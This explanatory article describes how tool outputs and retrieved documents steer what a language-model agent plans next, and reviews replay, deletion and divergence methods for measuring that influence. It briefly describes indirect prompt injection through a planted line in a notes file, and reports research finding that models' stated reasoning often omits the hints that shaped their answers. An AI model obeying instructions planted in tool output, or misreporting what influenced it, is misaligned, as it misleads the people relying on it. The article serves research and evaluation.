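# How retrieved content and tool outputs shape what a language-model agent plans and proposes next

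## How tool results become part of what a model acts on

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model, which continues text by predicting what comes next, receives a task and writes either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a web search, a shell command or a database query. The surrounding program carries out each request and gives the model the result, and the model writes again. This result, called the tool output, might be a page of search results, the contents of a file, the output of a program or an error message. Developers use agents to write software, research questions on the web and query company databases. In all of these jobs, the agent's later steps depend on the results of its earlier ones.

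Much of that dependence is intended, because tools exist to inform what the agent does, but some is accidental. An agent may plan around a file only because it opened that file first, and a person who reads only the finished plan can't see this. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of the simple mechanism by which text from a tool enters the model's next decision.

### The loop, step by step

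*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. In its example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model produces reasoning and then a tool call, a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the reasoning, the call and the text of the file to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another call.

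A model's context is all the text it receives when it produces its next step. Bolin points out that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, which saves money because the provider can reuse its computation on the unchanged beginning. As a result, a file that enters the context at the first step is normally still there, word for word, at the fortieth. Codex leaves even outdated text in place. If the working folder changes during a conversation, the harness appends a message with the new folder and does not edit the old one.

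Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *ReToolSQL*, who train an agent to write database queries, have a compact notation for this. Let $c_t$ be the context at step $t$, $a_t$ the action that the model takes (a tool call or the final answer) and $o_t$ the tool output that comes back. Then

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = [\,c_t;\ a_t;\ o_t\,].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its parameters $\theta$, considered as a probability distribution over possible actions, and the semicolons join pieces of text end to end. The full sequence of reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and final answer on one task is the trajectory. Writing out the second equation from the beginning gives

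$$c_t = [\,c_0;\ a_0;\ o_0;\ a_1;\ o_1;\ \dots;\ a_{t-1};\ o_{t-1}\,],$$

so the first tool output, $o_0$, is among the conditions for every action from $a_1$ onwards.

The first equation gives a distribution over actions, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs. A tool output usually makes some actions more likely and others less likely, rather than switching an action on or off. The change shows up in how often the agent takes each action over many runs.

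An early tool output can also affect a late step in two ways. If the text is still in the context, the model conditions on it directly. The output can also have an indirect effect through the agent's intermediate actions. The first search results affect the second query, the second query determines which pages come back, and the agent then chooses among those pages. By the tenth step, the first results might have no direct effect but still have influenced which information the agent has.

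Returned text normally stays in the context, but some may be removed because a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers, notes that tool results, reasoning and user messages accumulate until they reach the limit or until developers are paying for text that no longer helps. Codex handles this with compaction. Once the history passes a certain length, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it. Anthropic offers a feature that clears old tool calls and their results as the context nears its limit. Either method can remove the original wording of a tool output without undoing what the agent did after reading it. For example, a plan the agent based on a file may well remain after the file's text is removed from the context.

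### Tokens and role markers

Models work on tokens, which are numbers that stand for short pieces of text. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard description of what a language model estimates: $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. The earlier tokens, $x_{<t}$, can include the user's request, the model's own reasoning and a web page written by a stranger, and the expression has no term for who wrote them.

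Extra tokens distinguish tool results from the other messages in a model's context. In the "harmony" format, which OpenAI documents in a guide for its open-weight gpt-oss models, each message starts with a special marker and a short header that names a role. Another marker introduces the content, and a third closes the message. In the guide's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes one line of reasoning and a call to a weather function. The harness then adds a message whose header names that function as the author and whose content gives the weather as sunny and 20 degrees. The opening of a new assistant message follows, and the model continues from there. The line of reasoning also stays in the context, because OpenAI tells developers to pass earlier reasoning back to the model while it is in the middle of using tools.

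When instructions conflict, the order of priority among roles is system, developer, user, assistant, then tool. This ranking applies to instructions, not to information. The temperature in San Francisco comes from a tool, the lowest role, and the answer should rest on it entirely. The model learns the ranking in training, and the message format does not enforce it, so a token inside a tool message can change the probabilities of what follows like any other token.

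### What training does with tool output

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable. With a search agent, much of the text in each attempt comes from a search engine, so developers need to track which tokens the model generated.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, solved it with a mask. They define $I(y_t)=1$ if the model generated token $y_t$ and $I(y_t)=0$ if the token came from a retrieved passage. Leaving out the details of the algorithm, the training objective has the form

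$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\frac{\sum_t I(y_t)\, g_t(\theta)}{\sum_t I(y_t)},$$

where $g_t$ depends on the probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ that the model gives to token $y_t$, after the question $x$ and everything so far. Retrieved tokens drop out of the sum, so they never appear to the left of the bar as something to make more or less probable. They remain to its right, in $y_{<t}$. Training therefore shapes how the model responds to search results and applies no pressure on it to produce them.

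Jin and colleagues compared the two versions on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Averaged over seven question-answering datasets, the masked version gave exactly the right answer 43.1% of the time and the unmasked version 34.3%. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains a model against a simulated search engine, reports a much smaller gap on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The average score was 36.07 with the mask and 34.53 without, and the scores were identical on two of the seven datasets. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but masking is common. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) masks retrieved text so that the model does not learn to predict "corpus text it never chose", and Kakkar and colleagues do so because their agent might otherwise memorise the contents of particular databases. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical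 guide, says to mask any text the model did not write, without exception.

In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) measured how well their models predicted a terminal's replies in 2,168 trajectories of a larger model working at a command line. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which masks terminal output from the loss, raised the share of tasks solved but barely changed the quality of these predictions, which the models could already make to some degree. When they added a second, lightly weighted loss that trains the model to predict terminal output, predictions improved sharply, and an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on a public set of 89 terminal tasks rose from 2.70% to 5.17%.

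I think this is compatible with the masking results. Without a mask, *Search-R1* would make retrieved text more or less likely depending on whether the attempt succeeded, as though the model had chosen the text. ECHO trains the model only to predict that kind of text accurately, whatever the outcome. Masking is therefore common but not required. The weight on ECHO's prediction objective still has to be small, because when Shrivastava and colleagues quadrupled it, some runs collapsed into commands whose output was easy to predict but useless. Ran, Chen and colleagues (*Model What Matters*, 2026) also found that ECHO sometimes did worse than plain reinforcement learning on question answering and web shopping.

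Rewarding a correct final answer reinforces the responses to tool output that tend to produce one, regardless of why the model responded that way. If the top search result usually held the answer during training, a habit of trusting the top result would earn the same reward as a habit of reading and weighing all the results.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up a web service. The agent lists the project's files and opens one that looks relevant, which contains notes about caching (storing results so the service doesn't have to compute them again). It then searches the code for the settings that control how long the cache keeps each result. It writes a plan with three options: keep results longer, enlarge the cache, or put a second cache in front of the database. It chooses the first and edits the code.

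Suppose that without the notes in its context, the same agent usually starts by timing the service's requests, and its plans usually mention a missing database index and a slow loop as well as caching. This is its default behaviour, meaning what it does on the same task when the content under study is absent. Finding the default takes a comparison run without the notes, because the plan itself doesn't show it. In this example, the notes have changed three things.

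The next query is different, since the agent searched for cache settings when it would otherwise have timed requests. The chosen action may be different too. The option set has also shrunk. This is the set of distinct alternatives that an agent raises or tries before it chooses one, or that it proposes over repeated runs. Narrowing is a reduction in the set's size or variety relative to the default.

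These changes need not occur together. The agent might check the cache settings first and then write its usual broad plan. It might list the index and the slow loop as usual but pick caching because of the notes. Or it might have picked caching anyway, in which case the notes removed the alternatives from its plan without changing the edit. An evaluation that looks only at the final code would miss this last case, even though the developer has lost the chance to see the other options and overrule the agent. Tool output can also add options. If the notes had mentioned a fault in the database software that the agent would never have guessed, the agent would have added it to the plan.

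### Three routes of influence

Steering here means any change in an agent's later behaviour caused by content in its context. Some researchers use the word differently, to mean editing a model's internal activations. The caching notes could have steered the agent in three ways, any of which could have led to the same plan.

An agent can sensibly narrow its plan in response to retrieved content when that content is relevant to the task. For example, if the notes record that somebody switched the cache off last month, just before the service became slow, a good engineer would also write a plan full of caching options.

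The plan may instead depend on incidental features of the texts, such as the order in which they arrive, their length, their layout or their position in the context. For example, the notes may contain nothing about why the service is slow, and the agent may have opened them first because their file name begins with "c". If it would have written a plan about databases after opening the database file first, then the order of opening determined the plan, even though that order is unrelated to why the service is slow.

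Finally, the content may include instructions for the agent. For example, the notes might contain the line "All performance work goes through the cache; leave the database alone." A team may have good reasons for such an instruction, but an outsider can also plant instructions in a page that an agent might read, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.

An agent should respond to evidence, so it is not a fault for tool results to influence what it does next. The system built by Kakkar and colleagues depends on this influence. Its agent drafts a database query, runs it, reads the error or odd-looking result, looks up how the database spells a name or stores a date, and repairs the draft. A particular effect is appropriate if what the content says about the task warrants the resulting change.

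That can be hard to decide, because the routes overlap. The order of results is sometimes evidence. A search engine puts the page it rates highest first, so some extra trust in that page is reasonable, though how much depends on the engine. The source of a text can also be evidence. Hallinan and colleagues give the example of two question-answering tools asked how long a person with flu is contagious. One bases its answer on Reddit and a campaign group's website, the other on an epidemiology journal, and an agent is right to give the second answer more weight.

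A single tool output also tends to mix useful and useless material, and the agent's response does not come labelled with the part that prompted it. Ran and colleagues try to separate the parts with a score. They replace the whole output with one sentence from it and calculate how probable the agent's actual next response becomes:

$$s_j=\frac{1}{|u|}\log \pi(u \mid h, a, c_j),$$

where $u$ is that response, $|u|$ its length in tokens, $h$ the history, $a$ the last action and $c_j$ the sentence. Sentences that score well above the average for that output count as relevant to the decision. The score identifies what supports the step the agent took, and it is silent on whether the step was right. A misleading sentence that sent the agent after a useless query could score as high as a true one.

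### Anchoring and fixation

For the second route, researchers have borrowed study designs from research on two human tendencies. Anchoring is giving extra weight to whatever one saw first or most prominently. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) showed that people's numerical estimates stayed close to the number on a wheel of fortune they had just watched spin. Fixation on examples is reproducing features of examples when trying to invent something new. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) found this when they showed people sample designs before asking for original ones.

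Models can behave in ways that resemble human fixation, though the causes may differ. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, trace human fixation to memory: recalling some concepts inhibits related ones, and people borrow from examples without noticing. For models, they propose a cause that follows from $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$. Early ideas remain in the text and condition every later token, so a list of fitness products that opens with a tracking device may go on to offer more tracking devices. Their account covers ideas the model wrote earlier in the session. Files and search results enter the same context, so a similar effect is plausible, but experiments on tool output are needed to establish whether it occurs and how strong it is.

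## How researchers measure the influence of one piece of content

A trajectory records what an agent read and what it did next, but not what it would have done after reading something else, so a researcher who studies only trajectories can mistake a coincidence for an influence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give an example from ActBench, a collection of 24,000 trajectories from agent safety tests. Responses from services carried the malicious content in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but also in 84.6% of the test cases that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify. The first figure therefore mostly reflects how the benchmark's designers built their tests, and is not good evidence that services are an unusually dangerous source.

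Having another model read the transcript and name the decisive step hasn't worked well. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best accuracy at this was only about 14% on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed agent runs.

Researchers get better evidence from interventions, which are deliberate changes to one part of the context, made to see what happens afterwards. Many interventions rely on replay, which means restarting a recorded trajectory from a chosen step with everything before that step unchanged. Some also need a matched control, a comparison condition of similar length and form that lacks only the feature under study.

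### The paired contrast

Most of these experiments produce the same basic number. Let $Z_w$ be an outcome on task $w$, such as 1 if the agent's plan mentions a database index and 0 if it doesn't. The paired contrast is the average over $n$ tasks of the outcome with the content minus the outcome without it:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w=1}^{n}\big[\,Z_w(\text{with}) - Z_w(\text{without})\,\big].$$

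*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) uses this contrast to compare the same agent on the same question under two different histories. Pairing matters because tasks vary a lot. If the agent saw the caching notes only on the hard tasks, researchers would wrongly attribute the effects of the difficulty to the notes.

Suppose a researcher runs the agent on 100 slow web services, with and without the caching notes from the earlier example. The agent's plan mentions a database index for 60 services without the notes and for 35 with them, so $\Delta = -0.25$. This average can hide changes in opposite directions. It would be the same if the notes removed the index from 25 plans and added it to none, or removed it from 35 and added it to 10 others.

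### Six ways to change what an agent sees

The most direct way to measure an item's influence is to delete it and rerun the agent from that point. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, do this with an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia and sees ten documents per search. They delete one document, give the agent the other nine and let it continue, then repeat this for every other document it saw. The steps before the deletion are identical in the original run and the rerun. The comparison shows whether the agent needed the document given the other nine, which is a narrower question than whether it used the document. If two documents contain the same crucial name, deleting either one may change nothing, even though deleting both would leave the agent stuck.

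Researchers can also keep every document and change only the order. Xiao and Yu give an agent a first page of three search results, in which one document supports the right answer, one supports a wrong answer and one is neutral. They use two versions of the page, which differ only in which of the two opposing documents comes first. Since both versions contain the same documents, a consistent difference in the agent's answers must come from the order. Xiao and Yu chose the order themselves, so it did not reflect the documents' quality, but the agent could not know this.

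Xiao and Yu's comparison between agents that search and models that receive all the evidence at once is less tightly controlled. The models without search get full texts rather than snippets and don't have to use tool calls to open documents. Xiao and Yu also shuffle the remaining evidence separately in each version, so the versions differ in more than which item comes first.

A researcher can replace a tool output with a different one, for example by changing a timing result so that the database takes 900 milliseconds instead of 20. The rest of the result, including its length and position, can stay almost the same. Of the designs, this is the best for telling whether an agent is using evidence sensibly or just reacting to how it is presented, because the researcher knows how the new fact should change the plan. If the agent still proposes a bigger cache after seeing that the database is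 slow, it isn't using the measurement.

The substitute can also present the same facts in another form. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents answered questions with a chemistry simulator. Some had the simulator's output placed directly in their context, and others had to retrieve the parts they wanted. The agents that had to retrieve output missed 24 questions that the agents with direct output got right, but the retrieval step caused only seven of these misses. In two others, the agent had the right value but still made a mistake, and in the remaining fifteen it had failed to build a working simulation. In seven of those fifteen, the agent with direct output had also failed to build one, but got the question right by picking the nearest option. The comparison measured the total difference correctly, but someone had to read the paired runs to find its causes.

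Researchers can also measure influence by changing a claim's source label while keeping its wording the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment from *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) that moved identical wrong claims between a model's own reasoning and messages attributed to a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims changed by 23 to 93 percentage points.

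For influences that build up over many steps, researchers insert a fabricated history. Xiao and Yu write up to ten searches and their results into the agent's context as though the agent had already made them. All ten follow a trail that leads nowhere. An agent that then sticks to the trail might be doing so because of the trail, or because any long history makes it less flexible. They therefore build a neutral history from the same collection of documents, with ten searches, three results per search and a total length within 5% of the dead-end version. It mentions none of the documents that lead to an answer. If $p_0$, $p_N$ and $p_D$ are the rates at which agents change strategy with no history, the neutral history and the dead-end history, then

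$$p_0 - p_D = (p_0 - p_N) + (p_N - p_D).$$

The first bracket is the effect of having any history, and the second is the additional effect of the dead end. For example, if the rates were 90%, 80% and 50%, the history would account for 10 points of the 40-point drop and the dead end for the other 30.

The neutral history is a good control, but it still carries information, since it shows ten searches that found nothing useful. A fabricated history may also differ from anything the agent would have done on its own. Xiao and Yu also had to leave Claude Fable 5 out of this comparison because its safety layer filters fabricated tool histories.

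Finally, a researcher can withhold all the content. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) do this in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, where they ask models for research ideas on a topic with either eight retrieved papers or none. The run without papers shows the model's default behaviour, which a comparison between two sets of papers can't show. But the two runs differ in length, format and information, so comparing them can't identify what in the papers mattered. Full agents complicate the comparison further, because an agent that loses one source may look for the same facts elsewhere.

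### Why one replay isn't enough

Suppose an agent picks option X in 70% of runs with a document in its context and in 40% of runs without it. A researcher who runs the agent once each way will see two different choices with probability

$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.54.$$

Most of the disagreement between runs with the document and runs without it would occur even if nobody changed anything. Two runs that both have the document differ with probability $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$, and two runs that both lack it differ with probability $2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. So although a run with the document and a run without it differ more than half the time, this doesn't show that the document changes the agent's choice that often.

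The general relationship is simple. If the two rates are $p$ and $q$, then

$$\underbrace{p(1-q) + q(1-p)}_{\text{different inputs}} - \underbrace{\big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big]}_{\text{average for identical inputs}} = (p-q)^2.$$

A document that shifts an agent's choice by 30 percentage points can raise the disagreement between runs by only 9 points, from 45% to 54%. Researchers therefore need to repeat runs with identical inputs to measure how often they disagree even when the content stays the same.

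Researchers also use those repeats to estimate the rates. With $m$ runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference between the rates in this example is $\sqrt{0.45/m}$. With 20 runs per condition, it is about 15 percentage points, which is barely small enough to distinguish a 30-point effect from zero. With 100 runs, it is just under 7 points.

Researchers who only need the average effect across many tasks can run each task once per condition, because noise raises some of the paired differences and lowers others, and it cancels out in the average. But if they count how many documents "changed the outcome", noise inflates the result, because every random change adds to the count. Repeated runs are therefore most important for claims about a single document or about the share of documents that matter.

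Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always takes the most probable token, reduces random variation between runs but may not remove it. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The completions differed because the computation depends slightly on how many other requests the server is handling. In a long trajectory, one changed token in a query can bring back different documents. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use temperature zero and identical hardware but acknowledge that the model is still not perfectly deterministic. Mahale's rule is that researchers should not report an effect smaller than the one they get by replaying a run unchanged.

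Tools can also vary between runs, though some hardly do. When *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* re-ran stored simulations, 4,971 of 5,009 gave the same output and the rest differed only in the order of lines. Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied a test environment whose tools fail at random. They saved 24 intermediate states, restored each one five times and let a fixed program, instead of a language model, continue from there. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decides which tool calls fail. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original.

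Repeating the restored run would never have revealed this error, because every copy was wrong in the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to report how often an unedited replay matches the original run. The final scores were the same in all 24 states despite the differences along the way, so checking only the final scores would also have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether such differences would change what a language model does.

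Another reason to replay the unedited version is that a replay draws every later decision again, including those unrelated to the edit. Some replays of a failed run will therefore succeed just because the agent got a second chance. The score in *CausalFlow* (2026) is vulnerable to this problem. *CausalFlow* replaces one step of a failed run with several proposed corrections, re-executes what follows and holds the step responsible if any corrected run succeeds. If each run had a 20% chance of success whatever the correction, five attempts would produce at least one success 67% of the time.

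Mahale shows how badly redrawing can mislead with an artificial chain of four steps. One step is a retrieval, which returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a later step is an action that copies the retrieved value nine times in ten. The other two steps are coin flips that affect nothing, one of which comes before the retrieval. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the action. If both were 1 in a run, redrawing the retrieval and everything after it lowers the expected outcome from 1 to 0.5. Redrawing the earlier coin flip and everything after it also lowers it to 0.5, because the retrieval is redrawn too, so the two steps get the same score.

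Shah had already noticed the problem, and blames the latest step where redrawing still makes a detectable difference. Mahale instead reuses the original random numbers for all later steps, a technique called common random numbers. The useless coin flip then scores exactly zero and the retrieval scores $-0.5$. The two methods selected different steps in 52 of 60 runs on this chain, with Shah's always selecting the action and Mahale's usually selecting the retrieval. Mahale doesn't count this as an error by Shah, because the point where an outcome became inevitable can differ from the step that made the difference.

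Common random numbers can also wrongly score the retrieval as zero. In about one run in ten, the action happens to do the opposite of the retrieval, so the outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval is. Redrawing also gives zero for any step where the agent always makes the same decision, even if much depends on that decision. So a zero on one trajectory doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant. These results all come from synthetic chains. Mahale published a plan for an experiment on a live system without running the experiment.

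### Is deleting a document a fair test?

Shah defines five operations that a researcher can apply to a step of a trajectory: resample the agent's action, force a particular action, force a particular observation (the tool output), alter the context, or switch to a different policy (the model that makes the decisions). Mahale adopts all five but rejects a sixth, removing a step, because it puts the system in conditions that never occur in normal use. The argument comes from research on the internal workings of neural networks, where mean ablation replaces the activity of one component with its average. The rest of the network may then receive a combination of signals that no real input would produce, and its behaviour may reflect that unusual combination more than the component being studied.

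Removing a whole step from an agent's history carries a similar risk. The agent might see a tool call with no result, or find a file edit it has no record of making. It could spend its next steps working out what went wrong, and a researcher would wrongly count that as the influence of the missing step.

This objection does not apply to deleting one document from a list of ten. The agent still receives a result in the usual format, and search engines often return nine documents. The researcher restarts the run right after the edited list, so nothing in the history refers to the missing document. In Shah's terms, the researcher has forced an observation, which Mahale allows.

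Deleting a document also shortens the context and moves every later document up a place, so the measurement mixes the effect of the document with the effect of order. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues want to know what the agent would have done if the document had never been among the candidates, but in that case their search engine would have shown the next-ranked document in tenth place. A researcher could put a neutral document of similar length in the gap and check whether the result changes. That seems a better test when position is likely to matter, although the researcher then has to decide what counts as neutral.

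The objection is strongest when researchers delete content but keep later steps that depend on it. Suppose a researcher removes the caching notes from the second step of a trajectory but keeps steps three to ten, in which the agent discusses the notes and edits the cache settings. The agent now sees its own comments on a file it has apparently never read. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn of a similar inconsistency when researchers repair an error in the history but leave the damage in the files or database. They recommend restarting from before the error, or changing the history and the state of the world together.

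### Scoring a text that already exists

Replays take a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues use a method that takes less because it generates no new text. They take a finished research idea, remove one of the eight papers from the context, and run the model on the same idea again. At every token, they compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without the paper. They apply the method to models with open weights because it needs access to those probabilities.

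They measure the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$, let $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$ be their average. Then

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common.

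Suppose only two tokens are possible, "cache" and "index". The model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 with the document, and 0.5 and 0.5 without it. The average distribution is (0.65, 0.35). The first sum is $0.8\log_2(0.8/0.65) + 0.2\log_2(0.2/0.35) \approx 0.078$, and the second is $0.5\log_2(0.5/0.65) + 0.5\log_2(0.5/0.35) \approx 0.068$. Their average is about 0.073 bits.

Wang and colleagues average this over all the tokens in one part of the idea, such as its motivation or its approach. They then divide each paper's score by the total for all eight papers, so that the shares add up to 100%. This makes ideas easier to compare but discards the overall size of the effects. A paper with a 40% share might have changed the predictions a lot, or only a little if all eight effects were tiny. As with deletion and replay, two papers that supply the same thing can both score low because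 either can substitute for the other.

The score measures how much an already written text depends on a source, not what the model would have written without it. Suppose an agent's plan begins "Enlarge the cache". The document may have influenced only the choice of that phrase. Because the earlier tokens stay fixed during scoring, the rest of a plan about caching is fairly predictable with or without the document. The average over the whole plan would then be small, even if the agent would have written about database indexes without the document. The score could also be large when the agent would have proposed the same thing in different words. The sentence score of Ran and colleagues has the same limit, since it also starts from a response the agent has already given.

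No independent record of influence exists to check the scores against. The scores correlated at 0.454 with human ratings of which papers contributed, and the human raters correlated with each other at only 0.360. Wang and colleagues suggest that people weigh a paper that supplied a method differently from one that supplied a problem.

### Measuring the variety of options

To find narrowing, a researcher has to put a number on the variety of an option set. Wang and colleagues use embeddings. A separate model turns each idea into a list of numbers, or vector, such that texts with similar content tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. For $N$ ideas with vectors $\mathbf z_i$ of length 1, the variety is the average distance over all pairs:

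$$D = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\mathbf z_i^{\top}\mathbf z_j\big).$$

This distance is easy to compute for thousands of ideas, but it measures differences between texts. Wang and colleagues point out that two ideas with different wording may share the same scientific approach. For example, plans to "store results for longer" and to "raise the expiry time" describe the same option, but the distance between them won't be zero.

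Very different sets of proposals can also have the same average distance, $D$. Suppose a set of ten contains only two distinct proposals, each repeated five times, with a distance of 0.6 between them. Of the 45 pairs, 25 have a distance of 0.6 and 20 have a distance of 0, so $D$ is 0.33. Ten different proposals, each at a distance of 0.33 from all the others, have the same $D$. The Vendi score, which Wang and colleagues also use, separates these cases better. It is an effective number of distinct items, calculated from all the pairwise similarities, and is about 1.8 for the two repeated proposals and 3.6 for the ten different ones.

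Counting distinct options is closer to what a developer cares about, but a person or a model has to judge when two options are the same. The total depends on whether, for example, "add an index" and "add an index on the customer table" count as one option or two. The total also grows with the number of runs, so both conditions need the same number of runs. A plain count gives an option that appears in one run out of fifty as much weight as one that appears in all of them.

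If a task has known answers, a researcher can list them in advance and measure coverage, the share of the list that the agent raises. For the slow web service, the list might contain the cache, the missing index, the slow loop and other common causes. Different wordings cause less trouble here, and the researcher can see which options disappeared. But coverage doesn't count good options that are missing from the list. If the notes led the agent to a database fault that nobody had thought of, coverage would stay the same or even fall.

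The choice of runs in the set also matters. Repeated runs with the same documents show how much those documents limit the agent's ideas. If the set pools runs with different documents, its variety also reflects differences among the documents, so the set may be varied even if the agent has few ideas about any one document.

### What the model says influenced it

The simplest method is to read the agent's reasoning, or ask it afterwards which document influenced it, but this may be unreliable. Chen and colleagues (2025) added a hint to a question, found cases where the model had used it, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that it did so in fewer than 20% of those cases. This result may not apply to current agents reading tool outputs, because the models tested are now old and the hints were in the questions.

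In newer work on retrieved papers, Wang and colleagues asked a model that had just written an idea which papers it had drawn on for each part, then compared the reply with their divergence scores. The reply included the highest-scoring paper for 77.58% of the parts. Some of that agreement may be unrelated to the particular idea, because a model might name the same popular papers every time. When they substituted the model's reply about a different idea written from the same eight papers, the figure was 52.97%. The gap of almost 25 points means that the replies contain information about the particular idea.

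The sources a model names can also omit the paper with the highest attribution score. In one case, GLM-4 proposed a method based on "Indra representations", which one of the eight papers introduces by name. That paper had 82.73% of the attribution score for the approach, but the model named three others, which had about 10% combined. In another case the mismatch was much smaller, and the model named a paper only a tenth of a point behind the highest-scoring one.

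A model's account of a document can also be accurate but a poor guide to what the agent does. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) examined search agents built on four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. At 160 points per model, the study compared what the agent wrote about a search result in its next thought with the judgment the agent gave when asked separately at the same point. When the agent's thought stated a judgment, the two agreed 87% to 96% of the time. Yet the agents rarely stopped searching after judging the results useless.

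## How a returned document redirects the next search

One search often isn't enough to answer a question that leaves out a name the answer depends on, which *DeFT-RAG* (2026) calls a bridge entity. On three-step questions from MuSiQue, a public question set, a single search with the original question found all the necessary passages only 7% of the time. An agent can do better if it reads the first results, picks out the missing name and searches for it.

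Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe a case in which their agent was asked for the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. One passage from its first search says that Linda Lingle was the sixth governor but doesn't mention her party. A model given only the question and this passage can't answer, but the agent can put "Linda Lingle" into its next query and find a passage that gives her party. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call such documents bridge evidence, and they tried to count them by deleting documents one at a time and replaying the rest of each run.

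### Three differences and one score

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and worked on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a public set whose questions usually need facts from two Wikipedia articles. It could take at most four turns. After dropping runs that ended in a single turn, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had 23,322 observations, each of which compares an original run with a replay that lacks one document from one search. They recorded three differences:

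$$\Delta_a = F_{\text{orig}} - F_{\text{del}}, \qquad \Delta_q = G_{\text{orig}} - G_{\text{del}}, \qquad \Delta_t = T_{\text{del}} - T_{\text{orig}}.$$

$F$ is the quality of the final answer, measured from 0 to 1 by how well its words match those of the correct answer. $G$ is the retrieval quality of the agent's next query, also from 0 to 1, and is high when passages that support the answer rank near the top of the first ten results. $T$ is the number of turns. For all three, a positive difference means the document helped.

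The differences have different scales, so Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rescale each one to run from 0 to 1 between the smallest and largest values in their data. Those values were $-1$ and 1 for the answer, $-1$ and 1 for the next query, and $-2$ and 3 for the number of turns. The sum of the rescaled differences is the Counterfactual Trajectory Utility, or CTU:

$$\text{CTU} = \frac{\Delta_a+1}{2} + \frac{\Delta_q+1}{2} + \frac{\Delta_t+2}{5} = 1.4 + \frac{\Delta_a}{2} + \frac{\Delta_q}{2} + \frac{\Delta_t}{5}.$$

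If deleting a document changes nothing, all three differences are zero and the document scores $0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4$. Suppose the agent's next query finds nothing useful without the Lingle passage, so $G$ falls from 0.6 to 0, but the agent still gives the right answer one turn later. The passage then scores $1.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.9$.

In the second form of the equation, one extra turn counts as much as a drop of 0.4 in answer quality, a rate that depends on the most extreme replays in the sample. A document therefore counts as causally useful if deleting it adds one turn to the run and changes nothing else. Opposite effects can also cancel. If deleting a document lowers answer quality by 0.4 but ends the run one turn sooner, the score is again 1.4, so a score of 1.4 means the deletion had no net effect.

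The median document scored exactly 1.4, and the median of each separate difference was zero.

### Useful to the agent but not to a reader

For comparison, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measured what they call static utility. They gave a model the question without any search history and calculated how much adding one document changed the quality of its answer. This is close to the usual idea of a useful search result.

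The two kinds of usefulness turned out to be almost unrelated. Their rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the documents in the same order and $-1$ if they put them in opposite orders, was $-0.026$. Splitting the documents at zero static utility and at a CTU of 1.4 gives four groups:

| | Deletion hurt the run (CTU above 1.4) | Deletion did not hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Document improved the reader's answer | 262 (1.1%) | 508 (2.2%) |
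| Document did not improve it | 8,331 (35.7%) | 14,221 (61.0%) |

The 35.7% in the lower left are the bridge documents. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had decided in advance that a share of at least 20% would support their claim.

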